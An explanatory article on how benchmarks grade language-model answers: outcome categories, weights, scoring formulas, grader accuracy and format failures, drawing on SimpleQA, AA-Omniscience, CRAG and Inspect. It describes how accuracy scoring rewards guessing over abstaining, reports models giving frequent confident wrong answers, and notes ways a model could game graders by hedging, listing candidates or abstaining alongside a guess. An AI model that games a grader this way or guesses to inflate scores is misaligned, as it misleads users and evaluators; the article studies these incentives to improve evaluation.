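# Grading Language-Model Answers Beyond Right and Wrong: Outcome Categories, Weights and Single Scores

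## Why right and wrong are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) mark every answer right or wrong and report the percentage that were right. Some use finer categories, which may separate a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance, or a half-right answer from a completely wrong one. Each category then adds or subtracts a number of points, and a formula turns the points into a score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that some standardized tests for people have long used similar scoring, deducting marks for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks.

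### How a benchmark scores an answer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, a documentation page for its evaluation tool Inspect, gives a simple example of grading. The model receives the question "What is 18 * 7?" as its prompt, or input, and its reply counts as one attempt. The test's makers have stored a reference answer, the answer they consider correct, which here is 126. A grader then compares the reply with the reference answer. In this example the grader is a short program that picks out the last number in the reply and accepts it if it is within one percent of 126, so 125 would pass. The program marks any reply without a number, such as "I don't know", as incorrect.

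Longer or less constrained answers need a more flexible grader. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A model can phrase a name or a date in many ways, so another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reference answers can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the disagreements and estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.

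Programs that check for a match are still the most common graders. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Of the 445, 20.9% used looser matching that allows partial credit, 17.1% used a model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

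The usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Under binary grading, each correct attempt scores 1 and every other attempt scores 0, and accuracy is the average score. Some benchmarks put each question to the model several times, in which case each reply is a separate attempt and the average covers all of them.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

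Binary grading gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention, meaning a reply that declines to answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can therefore expect *p* points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no idea when someone's birthday is. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns zero.

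*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) turns this into a small theorem. In its setup, a model has a finite list of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. The grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other reply. The model assigns each non-abstaining reply a probability of being accepted, and these estimates can be as vague or mistaken as one likes. They must still add up to at least 1, because the grader is certain to accept at least one of these replies. At least one reply therefore has a positive probability of earning the point, so by the model's own estimates it has a higher expected score than any abstention.

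There is little to dispute in the proof, but its assumptions exclude one type of question, where the reference answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias that describes an ambiguous scene, asks who is to blame, and often lists "I don't know" as the correct option.

The proof also gives only the direction of the incentive, and its size varies enormously. A model that knows nothing can expect 250 points from blind guesses on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, but fewer than three on 1,000 questions about birthdays. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly says that random guessing beats abstention in multiple choice whatever the model knows, while for open answers the argument holds only if the model has some signal above noise.

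Developers usually look at benchmark scores after training, and OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations (plausible but false statements). The proposed explanation is that scores affect models' behavior through selection. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a technique that makes a model more cautious looks like a step backward if it lowers accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points to selection among model releases as well. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to an earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text, and use grading to explain why later training has not removed them. The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much of the guessing in today's models it accounts for is an empirical question that the proof can't settle.

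### What popular benchmarks do

The argument would matter little if only a few obscure tests graded this way, so Kalai and colleagues checked how influential benchmarks treat "I don't know". They took four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, covering ten distinct benchmarks. Two of the leaderboards collect existing tests. HELM Capabilities has five and the Open LLM Leaderboard has six, with three tests appearing in both. The other two leaderboards each use a single benchmark, either SWE-bench, with 2,294 software problems, or Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 academic questions.

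Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give essentially no credit for an abstention. SWE-bench, for instance, counts both broken code and an honest admission of uncertainty as failures. The exception is WildBench, where a grader model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but the credit there is small. Kalai and colleagues reason that "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, the band for replies that do not meaningfully help the user, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations can score 5 or 6. They base this on WildBench's instructions and did not test how it scores abstentions.

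Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for prominence, so "nine in ten" is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The full HELM collection has hundreds of tests, including BBQ. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that four well-known benchmarks outside the ten, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. The much larger review by Bean and colleagues is consistent with this pattern but doesn't confirm it, because its figures cover how benchmarks match answers, and exact matching gives "I don't know" a zero only when the reference answer is something else.

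Finer grading is now available, but it has little effect on the overall score in the Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking from the company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations. Components worth about 60% of the total give a task full credit or none. Only 5% goes to a separate measure of how rarely the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. That measure comes from the company's own test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose results page shows accuracy, wrong answers and a combined score side by side.

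Models are not yet accurate enough to make abstention unnecessary, as it would be for a model that was always right. In December 2026 the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 79%, from Claude Fable 5.2, on a question set from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. OpenAI argues that accuracy in real use will never reach 100%, because no one could determine the answers to some questions from the information available.

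### Two models on SimpleQA

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives their rates of correct and wrong answers on SimpleQA without web access, and OpenAI published their abstention rates a month later.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
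| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The accuracy of o4-mini is two percentage points higher, which amounts to roughly 90 more correct answers over 4,326 questions. But o4-mini also gives roughly 2,100 more wrong answers, or about two dozen extra errors for each extra correct answer (the ratio is loose because the published percentages are rounded). Someone who used o4-mini to look up facts of this kind would get a false answer three times out of four and almost never an "I don't know."

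The two-point lead does not necessarily mean that o4-mini has more knowledge. A model that answers nearly every question will get some right through luck or partial recall, and a model that abstains when unsure will miss those points. When Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer on 63.2%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and gave no answer on 2.6%. The pattern was the same and o4-mini's lead in accuracy was wider, but that lead disappeared when the prompt told both models to guess.

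SimpleQA exaggerates the contrast between the two models. It includes a question only if at least one of four replies from earlier OpenAI models was wrong, so it has many questions whose answers models tend not to know. On an easy test, the two models' habits would hardly show because neither model would often be in doubt.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarize them, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy cannot express these three ranks because it has only two grades, 1 and 0.

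### The four parts of a scoring scheme

A grading scheme with more categories than right and wrong has four parts: the replies the model may give, the categories the grader sorts them into, the weight of each category, and the rule that combines the weighted results into a score. It helps to consider each part separately, because two schemes can share three parts and still reward quite different behavior.

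The possible outcomes depend first on which replies the task allows. A multiple-choice exam that accepts only A, B, C or D gives a model no way to abstain. SimpleQA takes free text, so a model can decline in its own words. In one evaluation of long office tasks described by Artificial Analysis, the model has one tool for submitting its finished files and another for declaring the task impossible.

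Every possible reply has to fit exactly one category. SimpleQA has three categories, and Inspect has four built in: correct, incorrect, partial and no answer.

A category's weight is the number of points an answer in that category gains or loses. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's default weights are 1 for correct, 0.5 for partial, and 0 for both incorrect and no answer. A model therefore still loses nothing by guessing, even with four categories. Making abstention a separate category shows it in the results, but the incentive to guess remains until the weights change. No single set of weights suits every purpose. Kalai and colleagues observe, for example, that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator.

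The commonest combining rule is the weighted average. Write *s*(*k*) for the share of attempts that fall in category *k*, and *w*(*k*) for the weight of that category. The shares add up to 1. With three categories the score *S* is

*S* = *w*(correct) × *s*(correct) + *w*(wrong) × *s*(wrong) + *w*(abstained) × *s*(abstained)

and with more categories the sum simply gets longer. *S* is the average number of points per attempt.

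Accuracy is the special case in which correct answers have weight 1 and the other two outcomes have weight 0. It gives 0.22 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini. If wrong answers instead have weight −1 (an error penalty of 1), the scores become 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 and 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51, so gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher on the same answers. Readers can recompute the scores with their own weights if they have all three shares, but not from accuracy alone.

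Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the weights affect the order of the models. Adding the same number to every weight raises every model's score by that number, because the shares add up to 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 for correct, wrong and abstained therefore rank models the same way as weights of 2, 0 and 1, even though the first set appears to punish errors and the second to reward abstaining.

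## Correct, partly correct, wrong or abstained

A scoring scheme assigns weights to categories, so a grader first has to decide which category each reply belongs to. This is easy for a bare "126" or "I don't know", but much harder for "I don't know, but perhaps 1923". Benchmarks with nearly identical category names treat that reply differently. The grading instructions define the categories, usually with worked examples.

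### How four benchmarks define their grades

SimpleQA gives each reply one of three grades by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges with a phrase such as "I think" or "possibly". A reply is not attempted if it omits some or all of the reference answer but contradicts none of it. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk" is graded incorrect, and a suggestion to look it up online is graded not attempted.

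"Not attempted" is therefore something of a leftover category, covering "I don't know" as well as any reply that is incomplete without being false. Other benchmarks have adopted the scheme. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the three definitions almost unchanged for 3,000 questions in Chinese.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) added a "partly correct" grade to the knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, in million Btu per short ton and to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but less detailed than the question requires. "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is not attempted. "Not attempted" is narrower here than in SimpleQA and applies only when the model refuses, leaves out the answer, says that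 it does not know, or asks for more context or tools.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard also has a fourth grade, but for a different purpose. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) grade replies to 2,104 general knowledge questions with SimpleQA's three grades plus "unknown", for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the reply matches the reference answer. A model could therefore give a clear answer and still be graded "unknown". Cheng and colleagues report that the extra label made the grading more accurate. They also average three grades for every reply, so a single reply can count as two-thirds correct.

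CRAG, a benchmark from Meta, tests systems that look up documents before they answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, sort replies to its 4,409 questions into four grades with fixed points:

| CRAG grade | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | A correct answer with no made-up content | 1 |
| Acceptable | A useful answer with minor errors or omissions | 0.5 |
| Missing | "I don't know", an empty reply, or a request to clarify the question | 0 |
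| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant information | −1 |

The border between acceptable and incorrect depends on the user's purpose. Yang and colleagues tell their human graders to consider whether the answer does what the user wanted and whether an error in it could mislead the user about what they asked.

Only human graders give half a point for an acceptable answer. For automatic grading, Yang and colleagues merge perfect and acceptable into one grade worth a full point, which raises the score of every system that gives acceptable answers. Human graders judged 59.8% of ChatGPT Plus's replies perfect, 13.3% acceptable, 1.9% missing and 25.0% incorrect, for a score of 41.5 out of 100. Merging the top two grades would raise that score to 48.1.

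AA-Omniscience, by contrast, gives partly correct answers no points in its main score. An answer of "25" earns the same as "I'm not certain", although anyone who needed a rough figure for coal coke would find "25" far more useful. The separate grade can still keep "25" from losing a point, because without it a grader might have to mark the answer incorrect.

### Hedges, double answers and vague answers

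Suppose a question has the reference answer 1923. The table applies three sets of grading instructions to six replies that are hard to grade. "Probably" marks a verdict that the instructions' wording seems to imply but no definition or worked example directly settles.

| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps 1921, but I'm not sure" | Incorrect | Probably incorrect | Probably incorrect |
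| "1923, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Probably correct | Probably perfect |
| "1921 or 1923" | Incorrect | Probably incorrect | Probably incorrect |
| "In the early 1920s" | Not attempted | Probably partly correct | Probably acceptable |
| "I don't know, but perhaps 1923" | Correct | Not attempted | Unclear |
| "I don't know, but perhaps 1921" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Unclear |

Under SimpleQA's instructions, hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model is graded correct for replying that it isn't sure but most people would say Malia and Sasha. It is graded incorrect for replying that Obama's child may be named James and advising the user to check a current source. This strictness makes sense because, if a hedge turned a wrong answer into an abstention, a model could avoid every error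 penalty by adding "possibly" to every answer.

Offering several answers doesn't help under SimpleQA either. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too. A more lenient rule would let a model get credit by listing every plausible candidate.

Grading schemes disagree most about replies in which a model says it does not know and then guesses. The instructions for AA-Omniscience include a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, with the reference answer Carl Ginet. In the sample reply, the model says it is not aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues grade this as not attempted because the model states that it does not know. The same reply would be incorrect under SimpleQA's rules because one of its two names is wrong.

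In AA-Omniscience, opening with "I don't know" spares a model the penalty for a wrong guess but also forfeits the point for a correct one. In SimpleQA, it makes no difference to the grade. Both policies are defensible, because some users will skim past the disclaimer and come away with a possibly false name, while others will take it seriously and look the answer up. Such mixed replies should be rarer in AA-Omniscience, because its prompt includes instructions to give just the answer, without explanation, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

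Grading rules also differ on imprecise numbers. SimpleQA requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", "115k" is correct and "113k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. The reference answer for coal coke has three significant figures, so SimpleQA's rule would make "25" incorrect and "around 25" not attempted. Under the one-percent tolerance in the UK AI Security Institute's arithmetic example, "25" would be correct. AA-Omniscience itself grades the coal coke example as partly correct, so nearly the same reply could receive any of four grades.

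Even a single set of instructions can be inconsistent. SimpleQA grades "Malia" as incorrect when the question asks for the names of both Obama children. By the written definition, this answer should be graded as not attempted because the name alone contradicts nothing, though it may imply that there is only one child. If the reply also admits to being unsure about the other child, SimpleQA grades it as not attempted, so admitting ignorance changes the grade in this case.

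The AA-Omniscience instructions have a similar problem with excess precision. They accept "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but a later example marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28. They also mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0, on the grounds that the reply is correct but incomplete. That reason seems to fit the definition of partly correct, though a separate note requires version numbers to match exactly.

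Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked systematically for such problem cases. Their benchmark is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They collected replies from several models and had SimpleQA's original grader mark each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output highly random. Then they read the replies whose ten grades varied most.

Two of the patterns they found concern whether an answer is right. In one, a correct answer includes extra information, such as a governor's full term of office when the question asked only for his name. In the other, a number is nearly right. When asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, one model worked out 180, while the reference answer was 200.

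The other two patterns concern whether the model attempted an answer. In one, the model claims that the information does not exist or is hard to find, and in the other, it challenges the question. For example, a model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and it replied that the show gives no precise number. The reference answer is seven. The reply looks like an abstention because it contains no number, but if the reference answer is right, it also makes a false claim about the show.

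Haas and colleagues replaced the rule about significant figures with an explicit range of accepted answers for each numeric question. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. Adding these ranges to the reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SimpleQA's combined measure from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

### Declared abstentions and inferred ones

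The *Severance* reply raises the question of what counts as an abstention. It could be a choice the model declares, as in "I don't know", or a judgement by the grader that the reply contains no answer, whatever the model meant. SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade uses the second definition.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how much the choice of classification method matters. Moon told twelve versions of four small open models to abstain when they were less than 75% likely to be right, then classified each reply in two ways. A model grader applied the SimpleQA instructions, and a short program searched the reply's first sentence for ten phrases, including "I don't know", "not sure", "abstain" and "unable to answer".

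On average, both methods identified the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions. The model grader found another 7.7% in which the first sentence did not declare an abstention, and the program found another 1.6% that the model grader treated as answers. These percentages varied widely between models. For three of the four model families (OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), nearly every abstention was undeclared, so the program detected almost none.

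The grader's category of undeclared abstentions includes both evasive replies and replies that stopped before reaching an answer. The released version of OLMo 3 produced 143 undeclared abstentions in 1,000 replies, and about a quarter of those had hit the length limit.

Evaluators who want to know what users receive need the grader's judgement, because an evasive paragraph leaves users without an answer just as "I don't know" does. Counting declarations makes more sense for testing whether a model followed an instruction to abstain. Moon recommends that evaluators state which definition they use and repeat important comparisons with a second method they have checked.

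The prompt can also remove most of the ambiguity. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the two methods disagreed on just 0.4% of replies. But the line also made the models abstain far more often, so it changes the behavior the test is meant to measure.

### How often graders are right

Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's verdicts, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two, an error rate below 1%. They did not formally study the grader.

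The check of the reference answers is less favorable to the grader. Of the 1,000 human answers, the grader marked 56 as incorrect, and 15 of those labels were wrong. These mistakes affected only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the "incorrect" labels. Because nearly all the answers were right, a few mistaken rejections made up a large share of the apparent errors. The same could happen with a very accurate language model. As the model improves, a larger share of its recorded errors may actually be the grader's mistakes.

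Yang and colleagues compared two model graders with human labels. Human graders agreed on 94% of CRAG replies, and a third, more experienced person settled the rest. Both model graders identified missing replies perfectly. In separating accurate from incorrect replies, Llama 3 was right 98.6% of the time and an older ChatGPT model 94.1%. ChatGPT mostly erred by marking accurate replies as incorrect. About 13% of the replies it marked incorrect were accurate, and it missed only about 2% of the incorrect ones. This bias understates scores, and at an error penalty of 1, each accurate reply marked incorrect lowers the graded model's total by two points.

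Moon's audit puts a model grader beside simple text matching. Moon labelled 300 replies without seeing which model had produced them or how the graders had marked them, and an instance of Claude independently did the same. The two agreed on 97.3%, and Moon then settled the remaining eight cases. The settled labels served as the standard:

| Agreement with the settled labels | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
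|---|---|---|
| Model grader (Qwen3-30B) | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| Second model grader (gpt-oss-20b) | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Text-matching program | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The last column exaggerates the program's weakness, because Moon picked those 60 replies from cases where the program and the first model grader disagreed. But 83.8% on a random sample is also poor, and the six replies about 1923 show why. The program would classify all four replies containing "I'm not sure" or "I don't know" as abstentions, including the one that SimpleQA counts as a correct answer followed by doubt. It would mark "in the early 1920s" as wrong. It would accept "1921 or 1923" as correct, because it only checks whether the reference answer appears in the text.

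Model graders also have trouble with unusual replies. A second audit covered 100 replies from Moon's training experiments, half of them chosen to include hard cases. The main model grader matched the settled labels on 89% of the replies, and the program matched them on 52%.

The choice of model grader may matter less than these differences suggest, at least for rankings. Cheng and colleagues found that the evaluated models ranked in the same order whether Gemini 2.5 Pro graded alone or on a panel with OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4. This agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that all the graders share, and grading errors still affect a model's score even if they don't change its rank.

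### Why grading mistakes cost more as the penalty grows

The effect of a mislabelled reply depends on the weights. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. If a grader labels a wrong answer as an abstention, the model gains *L* points it should not have. If this happens on a share *e* of all attempts, the mean score rises by *e* × *L*. Under plain accuracy, *L* is zero, so the mistake does not change the score. With a penalty of 9, mislabelling 1% of attempts this way adds 0.09.

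Part of that growth is only a change of scale, since a bigger penalty stretches every score. To remove this effect, divide all the weights by 1 + *L*, which keeps the distance between correct and wrong at 1 and leaves the order of the models unchanged. The cost of each kind of confusion is then:

| Error penalty | Wrong mistaken for abstained | Correct mistaken for abstained | Correct mistaken for wrong |
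|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a high penalty for wrong answers, confusing "wrong" with "abstained" is therefore nearly as bad as confusing "correct" with "wrong", while confusing "correct" with "abstained" hardly matters by comparison. Unfortunately, hedges, evasions and half-answers fall on the line between "wrong" and "abstained".

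Moon's results for OLMo 3 show how much the classification of abstentions can change a score. The 75% threshold in the prompt corresponds to an error penalty of 3. OLMo 3 scored −0.234 when the model grader decided which answers were abstentions, and −0.543 when Moon counted only declared abstentions. The classification of abstentions alone accounts for 0.273 of the 0.309 difference.

Most of the 0.273 comes from the 143 undeclared abstentions, which the model grader gave zero points and the declaration rule treated as answers. An evasive reply has no answer to mark, so for the second score Moon used the answers the same model gave when told never to abstain. Only 18% of those were right, so each of the 143 replies scored an average of 0.18 × 1 − 0.82 × 3 = −2.28 points, which lowers the average over 1,000 replies by about 0.33. Another 64 replies, which the rule treated as abstentions and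 the model grader as answers, offset about 0.05 of this drop.

The same 143 replies would have lowered the score by only about 0.09 with a penalty of 1, but by slightly more than 1 with a penalty of 9. For comparison, a model that answers everything correctly scores exactly 1 higher than one that never answers.

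## Format failures and off-task replies

The grades covered so far are for replies that contain an answer or an abstention, however vague, but some replies contain neither. A model may return an empty reply, run out of space mid-sentence, misspell a label that the grading program needs, or write a true sentence about something else. Sometimes the test software breaks down and produces no reply. Benchmarks differ widely in how they treat these cases, so the same replies can lead to scores that are many points apart.

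### The order of checks

A grader can sort attempts by going through six questions in a fixed order:

1. Did the run finish? If the connection, the test software or the grader broke down, the attempt gets no category, and the evaluator repeats it or records an error.
2. Can the grader read the reply? A reply that is empty, malformed or cut off before the answer is a format failure.
3. Does the reply respond to the question? A readable reply about something else is off-task.
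4. Does the reply abstain?
5. Is the answer correct, partly correct or wrong?
6. How confident is the answer? Some benchmarks use this to separate confident errors from hesitant ones.

Each check relies on the ones before it, since a grader must find an answer before comparing it with the reference answer. An abstention such as "I don't know" contains no answer, but it should pass checks 2 and 3 because it is readable and responds to the question. However, under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, scorers that search for a required answer pattern mark a reply incorrect and record an invalid format if the pattern is missing. They would treat a plain "I don't know" the same way unless the required format includes a way to abstain.

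Suppose a model is asked "What is 18 * 7?" and reaches its length limit after writing "18 × 7 = 126. To check, 10 × 7 = 70 and 8 × 7 =". A grader that first looks for the correct answer finds 126 and marks the reply correct. A grader that first checks whether the reply is complete marks it as a format failure. The grading instructions in *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a paper on checking answers to science questions, put completeness first and label any reply with an unfinished sentence "incomplete". A program that takes the last number in the reply would extract 7 and mark the reply wrong. Under the six-step order above, the reply is correct because check 2 rejects only replies that break off before the answer.

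The grader in *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) checks for abstention before correctness. The study tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. Models answer by filling in a form with named fields, and if a model sets the "abstain" field to true, the grader ignores the rest. One question was how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. A model entered the correct period, five years, but also set "abstain" to true, so its reply counted as declined. A grader that checked correctness first would have marked it right.

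Checking abstention before correctness also stops a model from benefiting by both filling in its best guess and abstaining on every question. If correctness came first, the model would earn the point whenever the guess was right and avoid any error penalty whenever it was wrong. *SCI-Verifier* similarly counts a free-text reply as a refusal if it gives an answer and then negates it at the end.

### Failures of the model and failures of the test

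An empty reply can mean that the model wrote nothing, or that the connection dropped before its answer arrived. Only the first is evidence about the model. Inspect therefore treats a failure according to whose output or equipment caused it:

| What went wrong | Recorded as | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reply lacks the required answer pattern | Incorrect | Counts as 0 |
| The reply is empty, or the scorer detects a refusal | No answer | Counts as 0 |
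| The grader model's verdict is unreadable | Unscored | Left out |
| The connection, test environment or scoring code fails | Error | Left out |

By default an error stops the whole run, so the last row applies only if the evaluator lets the run continue. In the documentation's example, a run has four samples. One is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in an error and one gets an unreadable verdict from the grader. Accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two samples count. An evaluator can also choose to grade the work a model finished before an error. If the third sample's partial work were graded "incorrect", accuracy would fall to 1/3.

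Averaging repeated attempts can hide some of these failures. If a model tries a question twice, and one attempt is correct while the other is unscored, Inspect's default averaging gives the question a full point and lists it as scored. It also converts "no answer" to zero, the same score as "incorrect", so the two can't be told apart unless the evaluator keeps the original labels.

Artificial Analysis tries to keep connection failures from affecting scores. Its software retries a failed request up to 30 times, staff review the remaining failures by hand, and the company does not publish results that persistent failures have affected. But in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows in simulated business software, a task that ends in an error scores zero. This is arguably reasonable for long tasks with many tools, because a model's own commands can cause a crash, and it may be hard to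 tell afterwards whether they did.

Truncated replies fall between the two kinds of failure, because the model wrote too much but the evaluator chose the limit. Artificial Analysis generally allows 16,384 tokens (word fragments) for models that answer directly, and the developer's maximum for models that reason at length first. A lower limit would turn some of the reasoning models' correct answers into format failures. Time limits raise the same problem. Epstein records a call that exceeds its time budget as an error and excludes it, which is fair to a model on a slow server but generous to a model that is itself slow.

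### Four ways to count a format failure

After setting aside the test's own failures, evaluators commonly count the model's format failures in one of four ways. The table shows the result of each for an invented set of 100 attempts, with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong answers, 10 abstentions and 10 format failures. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Treatment of the 10 format failures | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
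|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Count them as abstentions | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Drop them from the total | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.44 |
| Give them their own category, worth 0 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 |

Evaluations handle format failures and off-task replies in at least four ways. Inspect counts malformed replies as wrong. CRAG, a benchmark for systems that look up documents, gives an empty reply the same grade as "I don't know". Epstein drops replies that the grading program cannot read and reports them separately. *SCI-Verifier* adds a third label to correct and incorrect, for incomplete replies, repetitive replies and refusals, and the grader must also state which of these applies.

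Counting a format failure or off-task reply as wrong rather than as an abstention does not change accuracy. If errors carry a penalty, however, an empty reply is penalized as heavily as a false statement, although it misleads nobody. Counting these failures as abstentions is too lenient, because gibberish then gets the same credit for caution as an admission of ignorance.

Dropping failures is the only treatment that changes accuracy in the table. Suppose a model makes *N* attempts, fails on *F* of them and earns *P* points on the others. Its score is then *P* / (*N* − *F*). Giving each failed attempt exactly that many points and averaging over all *N* attempts would produce the same score:

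[*P* + *F* × *P* / (*N* − *F*)] / *N* = *P* / (*N* − *F*)

Dropping the failures therefore amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the other questions. That is reasonable for network faults, which are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones, but doubtful for a model that exceeds its length limit mainly on hard questions. If the model in the table could have answered only two of the ten failed questions correctly, its accuracy without format failures would have been 62%, not the 66.7% that dropping them gives.

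The gap can be far larger. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each three times. Several models had near 100% accuracy on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one run, so their rate of successful completion was much lower. A school that chose a tool only by its accuracy on completed runs would overlook these failures.

Whether unreadable replies count as wrong hardly matters for most models in Epstein's results, because the grading program could read nearly every reply. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 0.6. But Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein left it out of the results on the grounds that the remaining replies would cover a biased subset of the questions.

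Putting format failures in a separate category keeps the most information, since readers can work out the other three treatments from it. Graders still have to decide how many points to deduct for a format failure when they set the weights.

### Missing knowledge or a missed instruction

A model that fails to produce a readable answer may not know the answer, or may know it and fail to follow the instructions for presenting it. Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*, have data that bear on this. They gave 26 small open models the task of matching records from sensors and other city equipment to standard templates called smart data models. Each model had to pick a subject and a template from a list and return them in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Martella and colleagues sorted the replies to 228 records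 into six categories:

- output failure, meaning that the reply is empty, malformed or otherwise unreadable
- right subject, wrong template
- wrong subject, right template
- hallucinated output, where both choices are wrong and at least one is not on the list
- plausible confusion, where both choices are wrong but both are on the list
- correct

Abstentions have no category here, although the prompt tells models to return "NA" if nothing on the list fits. By the written definitions, a model that wrongly returned "NA" for both fields would count as hallucinating, because "NA" is not on the list.

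Microsoft's phi3.5 had the highest rate of output failure, at 83.3% (190 of 228 replies). Martella and colleagues used a setting that steers models toward valid JSON, but some replies still included stray text that broke the format. Others were valid JSON with a misspelled field name, as when phi3.5 wrote "datamodellename" for "datamodelname", so the program found nothing under the expected name. Martella and colleagues conclude that phi3.5 scored zero because it failed to follow instructions, and that it did not necessarily misunderstand the records.

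The detailed results cast doubt on that conclusion for phi3.5, though it fits another model well. The table leaves out readable replies to records whose correct subject was missing from the list, so the first two columns do not always add up to 228.

| Model | Output failures | Readable replies | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | 190 | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| qwen3 (1.7 billion, thinking off) | 95 | 120 | 97 (81%) |
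| gemma3 (1 billion) | 0 | 198 | 3 (2%) |

Nearly all of phi3.5's readable replies were wrong. The reply with the misspelled field also named a weather template for a record about public transport, so accepting the misspelling would not have earned a point. Format failures probably did hide a good deal of qwen3's ability, since four in five of its readable replies were correct. The comparison is imperfect because the records that led to unreadable replies may have been harder.

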